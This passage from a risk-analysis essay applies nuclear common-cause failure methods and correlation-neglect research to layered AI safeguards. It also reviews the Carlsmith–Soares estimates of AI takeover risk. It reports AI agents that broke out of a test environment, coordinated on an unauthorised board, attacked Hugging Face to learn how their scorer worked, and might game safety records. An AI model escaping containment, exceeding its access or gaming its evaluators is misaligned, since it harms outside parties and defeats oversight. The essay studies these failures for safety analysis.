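AI developers have no such database, but they have at least one near-miss with detailed public reports. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to METR's investigation, published that August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging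 Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

Several protections failed. The test environment did not isolate the agents from outside systems or from one another, and most of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's defences did not keep them out, and OpenAI identified the attackers only a week after the attack ended. Other protections held, at least in part. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, about 500 agents did not join it, and OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it had identified them.

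The protections on OpenAI's side shared a developer and a test, so one mistaken belief about the isolation could weaken both the containment and staff's monitoring of it. The message board was a different kind of coupling factor, because one agent's discoveries could reach hundreds of others through it.

To estimate dependence, a coder has to translate these facts into degradation values for corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility. Here are two defensible versions:

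| Strategy | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1, because nobody corrected the agents during the attack | 0.5, because OpenAI acted against them once it knew |
| Staged scaling | 1, because the test meant to hold the agents let them out | 0.5, because the problem came to light in a test, and OpenAI then paused some training |
| Reversibility | 0.5, because OpenAI could stop the agents but not undo the break-in | 0.1, because OpenAI could still withdraw the agents |

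In the impact vector for the incident, coder A assigns a weight of 0.5 to a double failure and 0.5 to a triple failure. Coder B assigns 0.475 to a single failure, 0.275 to a double, 0.025 to a triple, and 0.225 to the chance that no strategy had in effect failed. The two coders agree on the facts, but A's weight for a triple failure is 20 times B's.

The final estimate depends on the prior. The table below gives the chance that all three strategies fail together when each fails 10% of the time. The first row uses the pooled nuclear prior for groups of three, which has the weight of about 59 failure events. The second row keeps the same proportions but gives the prior the weight of one event.

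| Prior | Before the incident | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 59 events | 0.27% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Weight of one event | 0.27% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

With the heavy prior, the coders' estimates nearly agree, but only because the prior outweighs the one event they disagree about. With the light prior, which seems more appropriate for AI, their estimates differ by a factor of more than five.

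Both coders also chose to count the incident as a single event. Counting each of the 700 agents as a separate event would swamp either prior. One event seems right, because the agents were communicating and shared the same test. The incident was also arguably not a demand in the strict sense, since nothing suggests that it would have become a permanent disaster.

The NRC's rule also accounts for the chance that the safeguards that worked could have failed, which the impact vector leaves out. The episode ended as it did because someone noticed the break-in and OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it knew. If each of these steps would have failed 10% of the time, independently of the other, there was a 19% chance that the agents would have remained at large for longer. The 10% figures are invented, but a developer could estimate the real ones, and the result would be a better guide to the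 danger than how quickly the episode ended.

### Which failures reach the record

The public learned of this incident partly because the agents attacked another company, which disclosed it. When one safeguard fails but another catches the problem internally, the developer may not announce it. Missing these failures distorts estimates of dependence, because the alpha factors measure joint failures as a share of all failures.

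Suppose a developer has 960 failures of one strategy alone, 30 of two together and 10 of all three. Triple failures are 1% of the total. If the public hears of every joint failure but only a tenth of the others, triple failures appear to be 7.4% of the total, and the strategies look far more dependent than they are. If the developer instead reports all the failures of one strategy alone but conceals half of the joint ones, triple failures appear to be 0.5%. An outsider who doesn't know the reporting policy can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down. Nuclear plants must report certain kinds of event by law, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

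Dependence is also hard to estimate when systems change. Ma and Kvarfordt use a rolling window of 15 years because they think older data no longer reflect how plants perform, but developers replace AI models within months. If a generation lasts for 100 demands, corrigibility fails on 10 of them, and staged scaling succeeds on all 10, the upper bound on the staging term is still 26%. Pooling data from several generations would tighten the bound, but it assumes that dependence stayed the same, which is doubtful if systems are becoming more capable.

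### When the cause can plan

An AI system might take engineers' records into account, whereas steam leaks and careless maintenance don't depend on them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Agents that study how people grade them can influence the data people use to estimate their safety. In the worst case, the 3/n bound would apply only to demands on which a system chose to behave.

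This objection rules out relying on past frequencies alone for a system that conceals its aims. It is weaker for present systems, many of whose failures look more like ordinary faults. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, which a system carefully hiding its aims would not do. Records of such failures can still show which safeguards share an environment or a monitor, and a more cunning system could exploit those links too.

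Developers can also create failures on purpose by training several models to resist correction and then putting them through the staged checks. Thirty such models would provide as many tests of the staging term as 300 ordinary demands at a 10% failure rate. The models would need different kinds of resistance, because thirty copies of one model would be closer to one test than to thirty. Even then, deliberately trained resistance may be easier to detect than resistance that a system acquired by itself, so the estimated staging term could be too low.

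## Do people underestimate dependence when they judge layered protection?

Few joint failures are on record, so any estimate of how often the three correction strategies fail together depends heavily on judgement. An analyst can be right about each strategy and still misjudge the combination by overlooking what the strategies share. Economists study a similar mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat pieces of information that share a source as if they were independent.

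### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was imprecise but right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could work out the estimates of B, C and D from these numbers, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.

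In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because A's estimate of 12 had been averaged into each of the other three. Averaging those numbers gives 9.88, with A's estimate counting for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction expected from double counting. The mistake cost the second group almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

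These participants knew about the link. The instructions explained how the intermediate computers calculated the averages, and nobody could start without calculating some correctly. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect with a number, χ (chi), which is 0 for someone who uses the information correctly and 1 for someone who ignores the link completely:

answer = average of all four estimates + 3/8 × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

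Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median neglect score of 0.68 for the group that saw averages and 0.05 for the other group. Most people scored near one extreme or the other. Those with better school grades and reasoning-test scores neglected the correlation less. Tripling the payments led people to spend longer on each task, but the median was still 0.65.

The students were guessing about containers, which is very different from engineers judging safeguards. Still, the result suggests that an analyst might multiply the three strategies' failure rates even after reading that all three rely on one test.

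### What neglect would do to a safety estimate

In the hidden-flaw example, the staging and reversal terms are 50% and 69%. An analyst who ignored the flaw would use 10% for both terms and estimate the combined risk at 0.1% instead of 3.4%. An analyst who adjusted for the flaw only a third of the way, roughly as the median participant did, would use 23% and 29% and get 0.66%, about a fifth of the true figure. Nobody knows whether the participants' score carries over to safeguards, but even partial neglect would hide most of the risk.

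Neglecting dependence can also distort how an analyst reads the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks a system has a 50% chance of having a dangerous flaw. A review always reports "no flaw" when there is none, and does so 10% of the time when there is one. After three independent reviews report no flaw, the chance of a flaw is about 0.1%. If all three reviewers relied on the same test, the chance is about 9%.

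This second kind of neglect can also exaggerate danger. The participants' answers were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low, so the errors evened out over many tasks. An analyst who hears three reviewers repeat one false alarm would be too worried. But overlooking a positive link between the strategies' failures always makes the chance that all three fail look too small.

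### Guessing the chance of several events

An older finding points the other way. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

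Bar-Hillel's result applies to the chance that several events all happen, such as all three strategies failing. If each strategy fails 10% of the time, the result predicts that an unaided guess will fall between 0.1%, the product of the three rates, and 10%, the rate for a single strategy. A guess of 2% would be 20 times too high if the failures were independent, but too low if the hidden flaw were present. An analyst who multiplies the three rates avoids the error Bar-Hillel found but commits correlation neglect, because multiplying them treats the failures as independent. If the failures are correlated, the rough guess could be nearer the truth than the calculation, though only by luck.

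Bar-Hillel's result predicts the opposite error for the chance of at least one disaster over many demands, which people should underestimate. Someone whose guess for twenty demands stays close to the 1.07% for a single one will miss most of the 19% risk. The same person could therefore overestimate the danger of a single demand and underestimate the danger of a long programme.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

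Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying together a moderate probability for each.

The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, or 1 in 64 overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at 75%.

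Arbital concedes that a low forecast for Trump in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was more likely in the probabilities for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should be well above 50%. The calculation is the same as for the hidden flaw, with Trump's strength as the shared cause. Silver certainly knew that the chain rule needs conditional probabilities, but people find it hard to revise their beliefs as much for an imagined event as they would for a real one.

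The entry gives other reasons for distrust. People overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, and can add stages if they want a lower answer. Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

For the correction strategies, a preference for middling probabilities can make disaster look either too likely or too unlikely. Someone who answers 50% to all three questions in the chain gets 12.5%, which is higher than any estimate in which corrigibility fails only 10% of the time. The preference understates the risk when the true probabilities are above 50%. In the earlier example of extreme conditions, 12.5% would be far below the true 73%.

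### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's objection

The best-known dispute over this method in AI safety concerns an estimate of the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the risk into six premises about events by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it, and reached about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* with his own quick estimates for the same six premises, using a slightly broader idea of which systems are dangerous.

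| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 95% |
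| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares argues that a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. This gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix, and he finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between them. He thinks some underlying force probably links the steps, so anyone who imagines the early ones coming true should become much more confident in the later ones.

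For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, compared with 69% for six steps. He thinks the gap shows that he too raised his probabilities for the later steps too little. But the gap is only 8 percentage points, and he and Carlsmith are 64 points apart on the six steps. Much of that difference comes from their views on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether the damage would keep growing. We can't tell from their numbers how much Carlsmith's lower answers reflect a different view of AI and how much they reflect a failure to update.

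Carlsmith partly agreed. He wrote in his replies that he had been considering a higher number for the fifth premise, since people are more likely to lose control altogether in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself double his total to about 10%. His three-step version also came to about 5%, but this is weak evidence against Soares because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions agree.

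### In defence of splitting

Carlsmith's report had already listed the danger of treating premises as less correlated than they are. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said he did not see giving up on splitting claims as a solution. His main defence of splitting is that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some predictions do need many separate events, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery.

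Soares would prefer people to break survival, as well as disaster, into the conditions it requires. He offers an example, without endorsing its numbers, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, though each estimate sounds moderate. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

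That part of the dispute is easier to settle for the correction strategies, because under the strict definition of success, disaster happens only if all three fail. Only Yudkowsky's warning about conditional terms that are too low still applies.

Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy also include Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He admitted that fully imagining the earlier steps is hard. He still thinks the method helps people avoid overly optimistic plans, and he says businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors will become customers.

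The business case is weaker support than it seems. A company can calculate the conditional rates by counting how many people reach each step and how many continue, but those rates are missing for the correction strategies.

### Has anyone tested AI researchers or forecasters?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI researchers or professional forecasters neglect correlation when they judge safeguards. Enke and Zimmermann's participants and Bar-Hillel's gamblers made such errors in simple tasks, but experts might do better or worse with problems they know.

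The forecasting company Good Judgment came closest to testing this when it asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about Carlsmith's six premises. In May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of these is 0.2%, while the group's median for the whole argument was 1%. The product is lower than the overall estimate, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts. This is weak evidence, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the whole, and the premises concerned a takeover by AI rather than layers of protection.

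### Ways of asking that may help

The obvious remedy is to ask people for conditional probabilities directly, as the chain rule requires, but the evidence that this is enough is weak. Silver knew the rule, Kaufman followed it and still found it hard, and Soares's answer changed with the number of steps even though he was looking for the error.

There is better evidence for drawing attention to the shared cause first. In another version of their experiment, Enke and Zimmermann explained both arrangements of the computers to everyone, gave each person five tasks of each kind, and told them which kind came next. The average neglect score on the tasks with averages fell from about 0.54 to 0.29, although nobody had help with the arithmetic. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediate computers did had a similar effect. This suggests that people mostly fail to notice the problem or see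 how to approach it, and can do the sums once they have done so.

Carlsmith similarly recommends that arguments with many steps include whatever links the premises as a separate premise. In Silver's case, the forecaster would first ask how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For the correction strategies, an interviewer could ask how likely an AI system is to recognise tests, and then how often each strategy would fail with and without that ability. With the numbers from the hidden-flaw example, an analyst would get 3.4% without having to imagine a world where two strategies had already failed.

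Enke and Zimmermann told their participants exactly where the link was, so their experiment could not show whether a prompt helps people find other links. They expect a prompt to help only with the link it points out. For example, an interviewer's question about test recognition would not reveal a shared supplier.

Showing people less material may also help. With two computers and one average, the median neglect score was 0, though in that case the average was already the right answer. When Enke and Zimmermann sent more messages based on the same two computers, the score rose by about 0.34 on average, although the sums were no harder. A safety reviewer might therefore do better with one page that lists each test once than with a dozen reports that all cite the same test. Practice seems less promising, because people who traded in an experimental market and learned the true answer after every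 round improved little.

An analyst can also guess the probability of joint failure directly before calculating it, then compare the two. Nobody has shown that this makes estimates more accurate, but a gap shows which assumptions need another look. Suppose the direct guess is 2%, the product is 0.1%, and the analyst is confident that corrigibility fails 10% of the time. For the guess to be right, the staging and reversal terms would have to average about 45%, and the analyst can ask what shared cause could make them that high.
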